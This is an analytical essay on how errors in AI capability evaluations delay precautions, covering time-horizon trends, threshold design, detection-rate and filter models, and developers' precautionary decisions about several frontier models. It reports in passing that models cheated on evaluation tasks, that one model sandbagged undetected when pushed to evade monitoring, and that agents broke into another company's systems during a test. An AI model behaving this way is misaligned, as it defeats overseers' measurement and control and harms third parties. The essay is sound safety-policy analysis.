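Errors that depend on how capable the model is don't fully cancel, so they distort the trend as well as the level. In METR's calculations, noise in task lengths had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in late 2025. Broken tasks and token budgets likewise matter more for newer models.

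### From errors to months

A decision-maker can convert an error in a time horizon into a delay:

delay = log₂(factor) × doubling time.

By AISI's calculation, METR's 80% horizons have doubled about every 4 months since late 2024. At that rate, the difference between 71 and 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol is a factor of 6.3, or 2.7 doublings, which corresponds to about 11 months. The other differences convert in the same way:

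| Difference | Factor | Doublings | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction to METR's fitting method, at most | 1.25 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Noise in task lengths, METR's rough estimate | 1.4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, all tasks or private tasks only | 1.7 | 0.7 | 3 |
| Choice of tasks, in either direction | 2 | 1.0 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating discarded or failed | 6.3 | 2.7 | 11 |
| Cyber horizon, 50 million or 2.5 million tokens | 7 | 2.8 | 11 |
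| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating rewarded or failed | Over 23 | Over 4.5 | Over 18 |

Differences in statistical method shift estimates by a few months of progress at most, while differences in how testers run and score the tests shift them by about a year or more. If a developer plans to start precautions when the estimated horizon reaches the critical level, but the estimate is too low by a factor of 6.3, the precautions will start about 11 months late.

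The conversion from error to time depends on the doubling time. The same factor of 6.3 would correspond to 21 months if the doubling time were 8 months, and to fewer than 7 months if it were 2.5. When progress is faster, an error of a given size corresponds to less time, but there is also less time to discover the error.

A wide error range does not always prevent a decision. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 1 hour and 15 minutes to 5 hours and 50 minutes. That range spans about nine months of progress, but METR still judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement because even the upper end was below six hours and it saw no other changes that would have made the model riskier.

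### Forecasts that were too slow

Estimated trends in these scores have also been unreliable. In late 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and the UK government announced this figure with AISI's first trends report. By February 2026, AISI had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

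The first revision alone, which shortened the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7, raises the horizon's implied growth over a year from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of 5.9. AISI had checked its February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That check tests whether the trend depends on a single past model, not whether it will continue.

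METR's trend changed in the same direction. Its original data, released in March 2025, showed horizons doubling about every seven months, which would mean 2.4-fold growth in nine months. According to the January note by one of its authors, horizons actually grew about sixfold over the following nine months.

These misses should not count as independent evidence, because AISI and METR test many of the same models on related skills, and one burst of progress can make both trends too slow. AISI also warned that its fitted curve was not a prediction, and it does not know whether the two exceptional models belong to a new, faster trend. Revisions to the estimated *level* of capability have sometimes gone the other way, as METR's correction in March did. Still, anyone who had used these trends to schedule precautions would have been late both times.

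### Whether scores overstate the danger

Some researchers worry more about the opposite error, that test scores exaggerate what a model can do in practice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the limits of tests can inflate apparent performance as well as leave behaviour unexamined. The resulting uncertainty does not prove that a model has a dangerous hidden ability. A model that can complete a task also may not attempt it, or its users may not let it.

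Estimates of dangerous capabilities can be too high. AISI's cyber ranges simulate small networks with no active defenders, and the model starts with access that a real attacker would have to gain first. AISI says its results do not show how well the same skills would work against defended systems. In biology, it notes that knowledge alone falls far short of the help a trained researcher can give in a laboratory, and Anthropic expected its written biology trial to overstate real help. METR also reports that most reasonable changes to its method would lower its estimates of the 50% horizons of recent models.

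These are good reasons to doubt that a high score means imminent harm, but they do not refute the evidence that scores understate ability. Testers underestimate what a model can do when they elicit its abilities poorly, and they overestimate what those abilities can achieve when the test has no defenders. On some cyber tasks, the first error is known to reach a factor of seven. Nobody has measured the second as precisely, and it probably varies by target. A test range without defenders is a poor model of a bank but may be a fair one of a small business with weak security.

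The two errors may also change differently over time. Every model that attacks AISI's ranges faces the same lack of defences, while the underestimate from a fixed token budget grows with each generation. Even if the two errors roughly balanced this year, testers would have little reason to expect them to balance next year. AISI is developing tougher tests with active defences, which should give the first direct measure of how much the undefended ranges overstate models' capabilities.

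## Setting an action threshold for an AI capability

A developer who knows about these errors still has to decide which quantity to set a threshold on. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three candidates.

A *compute threshold* is an amount of computing power used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. A *capability threshold* is something a model can do, such as giving a novice working instructions for a weapon. A *risk threshold* limits the probability and severity of harm. For example, American aviation regulators say that failures that prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

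Each candidate has its main error in a different place:

| Threshold on | Error in the reading | Uncertainty about where serious harm begins |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Small, because developers can count operations | Very large |
| Capability | Persistent, and often towards a low score | Large |
| Risk | Very large | None, once society has chosen an acceptable level |

Changing the type of threshold does not remove the uncertainty. Replacing a capability threshold with a risk threshold moves the guess about which capability is dangerous into the risk estimate, so the developer knows no better than before how far the model is from the critical level. A compute threshold leaves the most uncertainty because it ignores test results, but developers can apply it before training starts, when there are no test results yet.

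Koessler and colleagues therefore use each threshold for a different purpose. The computing power threshold first identifies models that need closer study, and the capability threshold triggers the safeguards. The risk threshold helps to set the capability threshold. A company or regulator chooses an acceptable risk, maps the paths from capability to harm, and looks for the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so, which can put the threshold too low.

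They advise against letting risk estimates alone settle a decision, since AI has caused few incidents to learn from. A company bound by its own risk estimate also has an incentive to produce a low one, which would be a persistent error of known direction and unknown size. As one remedy, they suggest asking separate assessors about each step of an attack. They also recommend a wider margin for severe or irreversible harm, which amounts to a lower p*. Dutch nuclear regulators go further and divide the acceptable probability of an accident by a hundred when the number of deaths rises tenfold.

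### How tests miss a danger

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model how far a capability estimate can lag behind the truth. Their model has three parts:

1. The danger level of the newest AI system rises over time on a scale from 0 to 10. In their examples it rises by one unit per time step.
2. Tests cover the scale. A test for a danger above the system's true level always comes out negative, so there are no false alarms. Below the true level, tests detect the danger at a rate of k per unit of the scale.
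3. The estimate is the highest level of danger that any test has detected.

The estimate can never be too high, and it is too low whenever the tests just below the true level miss. If k is the same everywhere, the probability of a shortfall greater than d is e^(−kd), and the average shortfall approaches 1/k as the danger grows. (The paper calls this bias positive, but its formula subtracts the true level from the average estimate, which gives a negative number.)

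In the examples, serious danger begins at level 5. The published results correspond to detection rates of 2 and 0.5:

| Tests | Average delay in noticing, k = 2 | Never noticed by level 10, k = 2 | Average delay, k = 0.5 | Never noticed, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate up to level 10 | 0.5 steps | Almost 0% | 1.5 steps | Just under 10% |
| Rate drops to 0.1 above level 6 | Just under 0.5 steps | About 10% | 1.27 steps | About 40% |

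With the weaker tests, the average delay falls from 1.5 to 1.27 steps when testing above level 6 almost stops. The average leaves out crossings that nobody notices, so this drop is not an improvement. The shortfall also grows quickly where tests are sparse. Even with k = 2 up to level 6, the formula gives an average shortfall of 0.5 at level 6 and 3.6 at level 10.

Putting all the good tests above level 6 is no better. If the rate is 0.1 up to that level, the estimate averages only 1.1 when the true level is 5, so the danger arrives with almost no warning.

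The formula also yields an action threshold, although Bova and colleagues do not derive one. For someone with no other information, the probability that the true level exceeds the estimate by more than d is also e^(−kd). At a p* of 0.05, precautions should start when the estimate reaches 3.0/k below the critical level. With k = 2 and a critical level of 5, the threshold is 1.5 units below, at 3.5. With k = 0.5, it would be 6 units below, which is off the bottom of the scale. Tests this weak cannot justify leaving the precautions off, because even if they detect nothing, the probability that the system has passed level 5 is about 8%, which is above p*.

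In the simulations, a test that missed a danger in one system gives the same result for the next, so repeating it does not help. Only new tests, or tests that the system has just become able to pass, add information.

To study competition, Bova and colleagues assume that developers spend less on new tests as their systems become more capable and the rewards of releasing them first increase. At first the shortfall shrinks, because early spending has paid for tests that are still ahead of the systems. Once the systems outgrow those tests, a large shortfall appears just past the danger threshold, and the chance of noticing the crossing becomes very small. A developer who had judged the tests by their early record would have set the safety margin far too narrow. The simulation does not show how likely this is, because the fall in spending is an assumption. The paper supports that assumption with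 earlier models of technology races and some signs of hurried testing.

A limited testing budget also has to cover both dangers close to the latest estimate and those at the danger threshold. If a developer tests only near the latest estimate, each estimate that is too low leads it to aim the next tests too low, and the shortfall grows over time. Testing only at the danger threshold hides the trend towards it, and the lack of findings may look like evidence of safety. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between the two. They add that developers who start late have to build the same tests in less time and with less knowledge of how fast the danger is rising.

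Nobody has measured k for real tests. Real tests can also give false alarms, which would make the estimate less reliable as a lower limit.

### Starting from expected harm

Bova's model takes the critical level as given. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* tries to find it for misuse of AI by calculating, for each kind of attack,

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success.

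A model adds to the harm if it raises any of the three. The total harm also depends on who can use the model, so the same model could be acceptable inside a company but not on the open internet.

For cybercrime, the calculation starts from worldwide damage of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Unrestricted public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add an estimated $68 billion a year. The reference point of $1 billion a year comes from California's definition of a catastrophic risk, which applies that figure to a single incident rather than a year's total. To keep the added damage below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what unrestricted public access allows.

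The proposed cyber threshold, which is not derived from these sums, is the point at which a model first completes all 32 steps of AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, with a budget of 100 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 completed it in none of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 in 2 and Mythos Preview in 6. Under the harm calculation, a model that never completes the attack would still add about $50 billion a year in harm, mostly by helping with phishing and other simple crimes. Taken literally, expected harm would have justified precautions well before the threshold. The paper bases its case for the threshold on the visible change from no completions to some, and states that the threshold would stand even if the harm figures changed.

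That is probably wise, because most of the inputs are the authors' own assumptions. For one type of attack, the paper gives two estimates of the probability of success, 0.60 from the simulated network and 0.084 from multiplying the stages of an attack, and it leaves the sevenfold difference unresolved. It also omits the help AI gives defenders.

Safeguards are due when the lower end of an exact confidence interval for the completion rate is above zero, which is true after a single success in any number of attempts. A false alarm due to chance is therefore unlikely, but a miss is not. A model that completes the attack 20% of the time has an 11% chance of failing all 10 attempts, or a 0.1% chance of failing all 30 if there are 30 attempts. More attempts would not correct for testing the model with a smaller token budget than an attacker would have.

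For AI systems that speed up AI research, the paper proposes a threshold based on the pace of progress, without estimating harm. A company crosses the threshold if a model causes progress to run at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months. The paper measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, and compares each company's new model with that company's earlier ones.

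Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5's score from 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, 2.7 times the trend of 16.4. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to reach five times the trend.

A constant offset in the index cancels in this comparison, as it does in an interest-rate rule based on changes. But if a benchmark's computing budget limits newer models more than older ones, the index will understate any acceleration. The threshold is also late by design, since three months at five times the usual speed amounts to 15 months of ordinary progress. The paper acknowledges that the threshold is backward-looking and presents it as a minimum that every company should be able to accept.

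In biology, the same method produces no threshold. The paper divides an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiplies their probabilities of success. AI has already made large gains in planning, but further gains there have a limited effect. If planning succeeds 90% of the time, perfect planning would raise the overall probability by a factor of only 1.11. The danger depends more on the stages that require materials and laboratory skill, and experts have no agreed estimates of how much AI helps with these. There is also no test that covers all six stages, can still distinguish between strong models and has support from several independent groups. And since sophisticated biological attacks have almost never happened, nobody can check the estimates against outcomes.

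The paper describes a rule that would apply if the estimates were available. Safeguards would start when the 90th percentile of the estimated increase in an attacker's chance of success passed a fixed level, such as a doubling. This is the cost-loss rule with a p* of 0.10. The paper warns that laboratory automation is weakening the physical barriers, so the critical level for a model's knowledge may be falling.

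### Tracking risk with a filter

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose tracking an AI system's risk continuously while people use it. Their method resembles a Kalman filter that uses the system's observed behaviour as its measurements.

The hidden state has four parts. One describes fast changes in the system's interaction with its surroundings, and the other three describe slowly changing risks from its training data, its hardware and its algorithms. The belief about each part is a normal distribution. The aim is to keep all three risks within set limits over the next T time steps with probability at least 1 − δ. The rule therefore covers future time steps, unlike the cyber and AI-research thresholds, and δ serves the same purpose as p*.

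Banerjee and Raju assume that the monitor sees the system's inputs and outputs directly. The uncertainty lies in inferring risk from behaviour, which requires a learned probability model. None of the four hidden parts represents a consistent error in that inference. If the learned model consistently treats a certain kind of dangerous behaviour as harmless, the error can carry into the risk estimates, and a longer record of the same behaviour may not reveal it. An ability that the system never uses while monitored may leave no trace.

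They make their guarantees conditional on well-calibrated probabilities, so such an offset would undermine the guarantees as well as the estimates. Calibration has to come from outside the stream of behaviour. They propose a database of cases in which investigators have evidence of the cause from controlled experiments, incident reports and audits. These cases could reveal an offset, as an object of known weight reveals a faulty scale. New cases would stay provisional until further evidence supported them, so that the filter would not learn from its own unconfirmed guesses.

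### A worked example

None of these proposals combines the time safeguards take with the error in the tests. To see how to combine them, suppose a model's capability doubles every 4 months, the developer tests it every 2 months, and safeguards take 3 months to put in place.

If the developer does not start the safeguards after today's test, the next chance to do so is in 2 months, and the safeguards will be ready 3 months after that. In those 5 months, capability will double 5/4 = 1.25 times. So the developer has to ask today whether capability could pass the critical level within 5 months.

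Two allowances for error come on top. Let the estimation uncertainty s be one doubling and p* be 0.05, so that the margin of z times s is 1.64 doublings. Suppose also that the tests are known to read low by half a doubling. The threshold for the raw test result is then

critical level − 1.25 − 1.64 − 0.5 = critical level − 3.39 doublings.

Since 2^(−3.39) is 0.095, the developer should start the safeguards when the tests show about a tenth of the critical capability. If serious harm became possible at a time horizon of 40 hours, for example, the safeguards should start at a measured horizon of 3.8 hours. Halving the uncertainty to half a doubling reduces the total to 2.57 doublings, which raises the threshold to about a sixth of the critical level, or a measured horizon of 6.7 hours.

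This caution means that the safeguards will usually be early. With an uncertainty of one doubling, they will be ready between 6.6 and 8.6 months before the best estimate of when the danger arrives, depending on how soon a test is run after the threshold is crossed. Halving the uncertainty cuts this lead by 3.3 months.

The example uses the p* of a single decision, but here the developer is choosing between starting now and starting 2 months later. C should therefore be the cost of having the safeguards 2 months sooner, and L the harm that could result from the 2-month delay. If most of the error is persistent, the developer would learn little by waiting for the next test.

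The threshold is also sensitive to the speed of progress. If the capability doubles every 2.5 months, it doubles twice in 5 months, and the threshold falls to about an eighteenth of the critical level. A developer who is unsure of the growth rate should add that uncertainty to s.

### What to buy first

A developer can improve this position by buying better elicitation, more frequent tests or faster safeguards. The fair way to compare them is by how much further the model's *true* capability can rise before the safeguards have to start:

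| Improvement | Gain in doublings | Gain in months |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the uncertainty | 0.82 | 3.3 |
| Have the safeguards ready in advance | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| Halve the time that safeguards take | 0.38 | 1.5 |
| Test every month instead of every 2 months | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Remove an under-reading of known size | 0 | 0 |

The last row is zero because removing the under-reading raises both the threshold and the test results by half a doubling, so the safeguards start on the same day. Better elicitation is valuable when the developer does not know how much the tests miss.

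In AISI's cyber tests, a larger token budget lengthened the measured horizon of the strongest models by 2.8 doublings. A developer who has never tried a larger budget would probably gain more from doing so than from any other option in the table.

After that, the gains from elicitation may be small. Suppose the uncertainty of one doubling comes partly from the tests, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and partly from not knowing where serious harm begins, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Even perfect tests would then reduce the uncertainty only to 0.8, a gain of 0.33 doublings. Halving the time that safeguards take would gain slightly more, and having them ready in advance would gain more than twice as much. The second case, in which much of the uncertainty is about where harm begins, seems more realistic for biological risks because the link between test scores and harm is so poorly understood.

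The ranking also depends on p* and on the speed of progress. At a p* of 0.125, halving the uncertainty gains only 0.58 doublings. At a doubling time of 2.5 months, having the safeguards ready gains 1.2 doublings, compared with 0.82 from halving the uncertainty. Preparation is also more dependable, because its effect does not depend on a correct estimate of s. It makes sense if developing the safeguards is a small burden compared with imposing them on users. If development is the main burden, preparing in advance amounts to starting the precaution early.

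More frequent tests come last here because they save at most the 2 months between tests. They would matter more if capability rose in sudden jumps.

### Whether every new model would trigger the safeguards

A threshold at about a tenth of the critical level is 3.39 doublings below it, which is nearly 14 months of progress at a doubling time of 4 months. One objection is that every new model will cross this threshold. That is true of the best models' successors if the best models are already above it, but less capable models may still be below it. If the best model measures 5 doublings below the critical level, the developer has more than 6 months before the safeguards have to start.

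Repeated crossings are not evidence that the threshold is too low, because the safeguards start once and then cover later models. The relevant burden is keeping them running, and someone who thinks it too great is arguing for a higher p*. At a p* of 0.5, the margin for uncertainty disappears and the threshold rises to 1.75 doublings below the critical level, or about 30% of it.

The objection is stronger when the developer would use the safeguards after any plausible test result. The tests then don't affect the decision, as in Kaivanto's red zone or with the weaker tests in Bova's model. The developer can still justify the safeguards by comparing the downsides of using them with those of leaving them off, but should not present them as a response to the latest result.

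Some margins are also too wide because several groups have each added one for the same purpose. Suppose that testers, risk modellers and regulators each face an independent uncertainty of 0.58 doublings, for a combined uncertainty of 1.0. If each group adds its own 5% margin, the three margins sum to 2.85 doublings, although a single margin of 1.64 would be enough. To avoid this, each group should pass on its best estimate and its uncertainty, and the decision-maker should add one margin at the end.

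A more expensive precaution still has its own, higher threshold. If a halt to development costs 60% of the loss it prevents and takes effect at once, the developer has to allow for only half a doubling of growth between tests, and the margin for uncertainty is −0.25. The halt should then start 0.75 doublings below the critical level, when measured capability is about 60% of the critical capability. The developer would run the safeguards and continue development while measured capability is between a tenth and 60% of the critical capability.

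If a model can do harm only after release, the developer can also replace part of the margin by testing the finished model and delaying its release until the safeguards are ready. Growth in capability while the safeguards are being prepared then no longer matters for that model, so the threshold rises from a tenth to more than a fifth of the critical level. Each model finished before its safeguards is delayed by up to 3 months. Delaying release does not help if someone steals the model, or if it can do harm while the developer's own staff are using it.

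## What AI developers and regulators have done with uncertain estimates

AI developers have had to make these decisions without an agreed p* or method for setting the margin. Four times between May 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic or OpenAI tightened its safeguards before it had shown that a model had passed the threshold in its own policy. Each time the company gave nearly the same reason, that it could not rule out that the model had passed the threshold or had no definitive evidence either way. The evidence for this differed a good deal from case to case.

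### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic made part of its decision about Claude Opus 4 before it had the test results. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had judged an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below its threshold for weapons of mass destruction. But that model had improved somewhat on tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to come near the threshold soon. It decided to put stricter safeguards on its next frontier model, even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready in time and to start finding their faults.

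Opus 4 came out about three months later. Its result in the planning trial was just inside the acceptable range, but some outside testers told Anthropic that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. The Stack quotes Anthropic's finding that testers saw "substantially increased risk" in some steps toward a biological weapon, although the model also made serious errors.

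Anthropic explained that its policy required it to apply the stricter standard to any model that it had not shown to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold, so mixed evidence like this was a reason to take precautions.

The safeguards were fairly narrow. Separate AI models checked users' prompts and Opus 4's answers and blocked a small class of information, at first only about biological weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the model from theft. Anthropic expected a moderate increase in computing costs and some wrongly blocked requests. It said it might return to its ordinary safeguards if further tests put Opus 4 below the threshold. A developer that can remove its safeguards later loses only the money it spent building them, so it has less reason to wait before adopting them.

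### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and operates a computer for its user. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but treated it as High.

The test results were mixed. On questions about unwritten laboratory know-how, the agent outscored an expert at the 80th percentile (63%) but did not beat the experts' consensus answers (80%). It did worse than the median expert at correcting faulty laboratory protocols. When the security group SecureBio gave it ten very hard questions that depend on searching the literature, it answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven specialists who tried the agent thought it would most help graduate students and researchers with laboratory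 experience. They also found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced user back by months.

OpenAI argued mainly that its previous models were already close to the threshold, so several increases that each looked minor could together push a model past it. This reasoning is sensible when every comparison is noisy. If a developer only checks whether each model is clearly more dangerous than the last, it can conclude many times in a row that the new model is not, even as the danger rises substantially.

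OpenAI also gave people without a biology background two one-hour quizzes on making a biological agent or toxin, one with ChatGPT agent and one without any AI model. For abrin, a plant poison, the average score was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. For anthrax, it was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, of at least 0.6 standard deviations, and found none. The results are fairly good evidence against an effect that large, but they don't rule out a moderate one.

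The quiz results are weaker evidence that the safeguards were unnecessary. Participants used a near-final version of the product, and OpenAI counted the quizzes among its tests of the safeguards. A small effect could therefore mean that the agent would have been little help even without the safeguards, or that the safeguards kept it from helping.

The precautions had visible drawbacks. OpenAI's monitoring system read all of the agent's traffic. On a deliberately difficult set of biology conversations, its second stage caught 84% of the dangerous content, but 35% of what it flagged was harmless. Other parts of OpenAI's response were harder for outsiders to check. The essay *ChatGPT Agent* criticizes OpenAI for not saying whether it had met its own "High" security standard, and argues that the standard is too vague for outsiders to test such a claim.

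### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI rates a model High for cyberattacks if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling them up, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. By November 2025, OpenAI expected its models to cross this threshold soon. In February 2026 it applied the rating to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as a precaution.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests with "canary" thresholds, one each for finding weaknesses, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so these tests alone could not establish whether it was High.

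Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. The new model scored 90% on the consistency test and the old one scored 87%. OpenAI ran 34 tasks three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. The gain on simulated networks was more convincing. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, while GPT-5.2-Codex completed 8.

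The security firm Irregular found a smaller change. In its tests, GPT-5.3-Codex did better than GPT-5.2-Codex at attacking simulated networks, but about the same at finding weaknesses and avoiding detection. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios.

Acting on a test that is necessary but not sufficient produces false alarms by design, which is acceptable if the precautions are mild. In this case they were mild. Logged-in users kept default access to the advanced functions, under monitoring, and only those who often used the riskiest ones had to prove their identity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left out the uncertainty when he announced the model. Fortune (2026) quotes him as calling it the first "that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", although the system card says only that OpenAI could not rule this out.

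### GPT-6 Astra

The fourth decision concerned a higher level, "Critical". A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from a few days of test results and expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor every use of the model with tools.

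OpenAI then collected better evidence. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 1 September 2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

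Twenty-five days passed between "cannot rule out" and a firm rating. OpenAI already had many of the precautions running while it waited for better estimates, which removed most of the usual objection that harm may occur in the meantime. The delay still used computing power and held up training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. OpenAI also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Astra's rating does not fully explain these measures, because OpenAI was also responding to a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test.

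OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. A low score from a similar model would therefore be less reassuring than before.

### Margins in written rules

Regulators and developers have also written allowances for error into their rules. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for improvements in a model after its assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, safeguards that users get around, and the accuracy of similar assessments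 in the past. Allowing for past accuracy requires the kind of error record that fisheries scientists use. The Code sets no size for the margin and no acceptable probability of error, so two developers could follow it and start precautions at very different levels.

Under its framework, Google DeepMind sets *alert thresholds* on its early-warning tests low enough to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. This allows for growth in the model's capabilities between tests, but DeepMind would have to lower the thresholds further to allow for persistent error in the tests. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

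Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set a numerical safety buffer. The company planned to test its models each time their effective computing power (the computing used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, and to design the tests to give warning at one-sixth of the effective computing power at which a model would become dangerous. Growth between tests could use up a factor of four, which left a factor of only 1.5 for everything else, including errors in the tests and the time needed to build safeguards.

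The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy moved away from fixed thresholds. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, the new policy relies less on tests that rule a capability in or out and more on overall assessments, which Anthropic publishes in regular risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had also dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

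An overall assessment lets Anthropic add a single margin at the end and keep judging risk after models have outgrown its tests, as Mythos Preview had outgrown many. But outsiders find it harder to tell whether Anthropic has followed its policy, because they no longer have a threshold to compare the results with.

OpenAI has kept its levels and added reviews around them. In May 2026, it published a document explaining how its practices fit the European code and a Californian law on advanced AI (OpenAI, 2026). By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to release. OpenAI held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

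### Whether the precautions came too early

OpenAI later judged that the precautions for Astra were not early. The best evidence on the two biology decisions of 2025 comes from a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They had 153 novices attempt laboratory work of the kind needed to produce a virus, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, which was the primary endpoint, compared with 6.6% in the group without.

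Those percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76, which are too few successes to estimate AI's effect on this endpoint precisely. A rough 95% interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so AI could have cut the success rate by four-fifths or nearly tripled it.

Hong and colleagues pooled the separate tasks to get a more precise estimate. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the uncertainty is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the probability is about 85% that AI helped at all, about 13% that it at least doubled the chance of success, and between 1% and 2% that it multiplied it by more than 2.8.

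Whether this justifies safeguards depends on how large a gain would cause serious harm. If a twofold gain would, the cost-loss rule supports safeguards that cost up to 13% of the loss they would prevent. If it would take a 2.8-fold gain, safeguards would have to cost less than 2% of that loss. The threshold is itself uncertain because an attack requires several tasks in a row. If the gains multiplied, a 1.4-fold gain on each of three tasks would produce a 2.7-fold gain overall.

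The trial makes it less likely that AI models of mid-2025 gave beginners a lot of practical help on average. It also fits Anthropic's expectation that written trials overstate real uplift, though the two trials measured different things. Someone who thinks only a large gain for beginners matters can fairly conclude that the safeguards of 2025 came before they were needed.

That would not make the decisions mistakes. Neither company had the result when it decided, and both had reason to think that their tests missed some of what the models could do. The trial also left out people with laboratory experience, whom OpenAI's specialists thought the agent would help most. Because the precautions were narrow, partly reversible and useful for later models, starting them some months early seems acceptable, though the same evidence would not have justified halting development.

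The trial also shows the limits of waiting for better evidence. Its results came out seven months after ChatGPT agent and nine months after Opus 4. By then both companies had released stronger models, and the results do not directly apply to those models.

### A probability for "cannot rule out"

One objection to all four decisions is that "cannot rule out" does not correspond to any stated probability. Read literally, the phrase fits every model, since no test can show that the risk is zero. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic used it without giving a probability in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, saying the company was not certain that Opus 4 posed a severe risk but had not ruled it out.

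In practice, developers do apply some threshold. Anthropic ruled out the need for stricter safeguards for Claude Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4, and its published figures allow a rough estimate of the probabilities involved. The probability that the true uplift was above the acceptable limit of 2.8 times is about 36% for Opus 4 and 8% for Sonnet 4. These estimates assume that the ranges of 13 points around the trial scores are 95% intervals, that the errors are normal, and that Sonnet 4's score was as uncertain as Opus 4's. If this trial alone had decided the matter, Anthropic's p* for passing that limit would lie between 8% and 36%.

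The probability depends on which threshold matters. The chance that Opus 4's uplift was above 5 times, Anthropic's threshold for significant added risk, is only about 3%. "Cannot rule out" could therefore refer to a chance of one in three or one in thirty, which would justify very different precautions. These figures account only for chance variation in the trial, and uncertainty about how written plans relate to real attacks would make them less precise.

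A developer might reply that a precise figure would overstate what it knows. This is a good reason to publish a range, and even one as wide as 5% to 30% would give outsiders much more information than the phrase does. Outsiders could also notice if the standard slipped, whereas with only the phrase, a company under growing commercial pressure could tolerate a higher and higher probability of danger without changing its wording.

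### Fixing thresholds in advance

A developer that fixes its threshold in advance gives up some of its freedom to change the threshold later. This is normally a disadvantage, as with the fixed warning threshold for bridges. Committing in advance can help only if the people who decide later will have different beliefs or interests from those who set the threshold.

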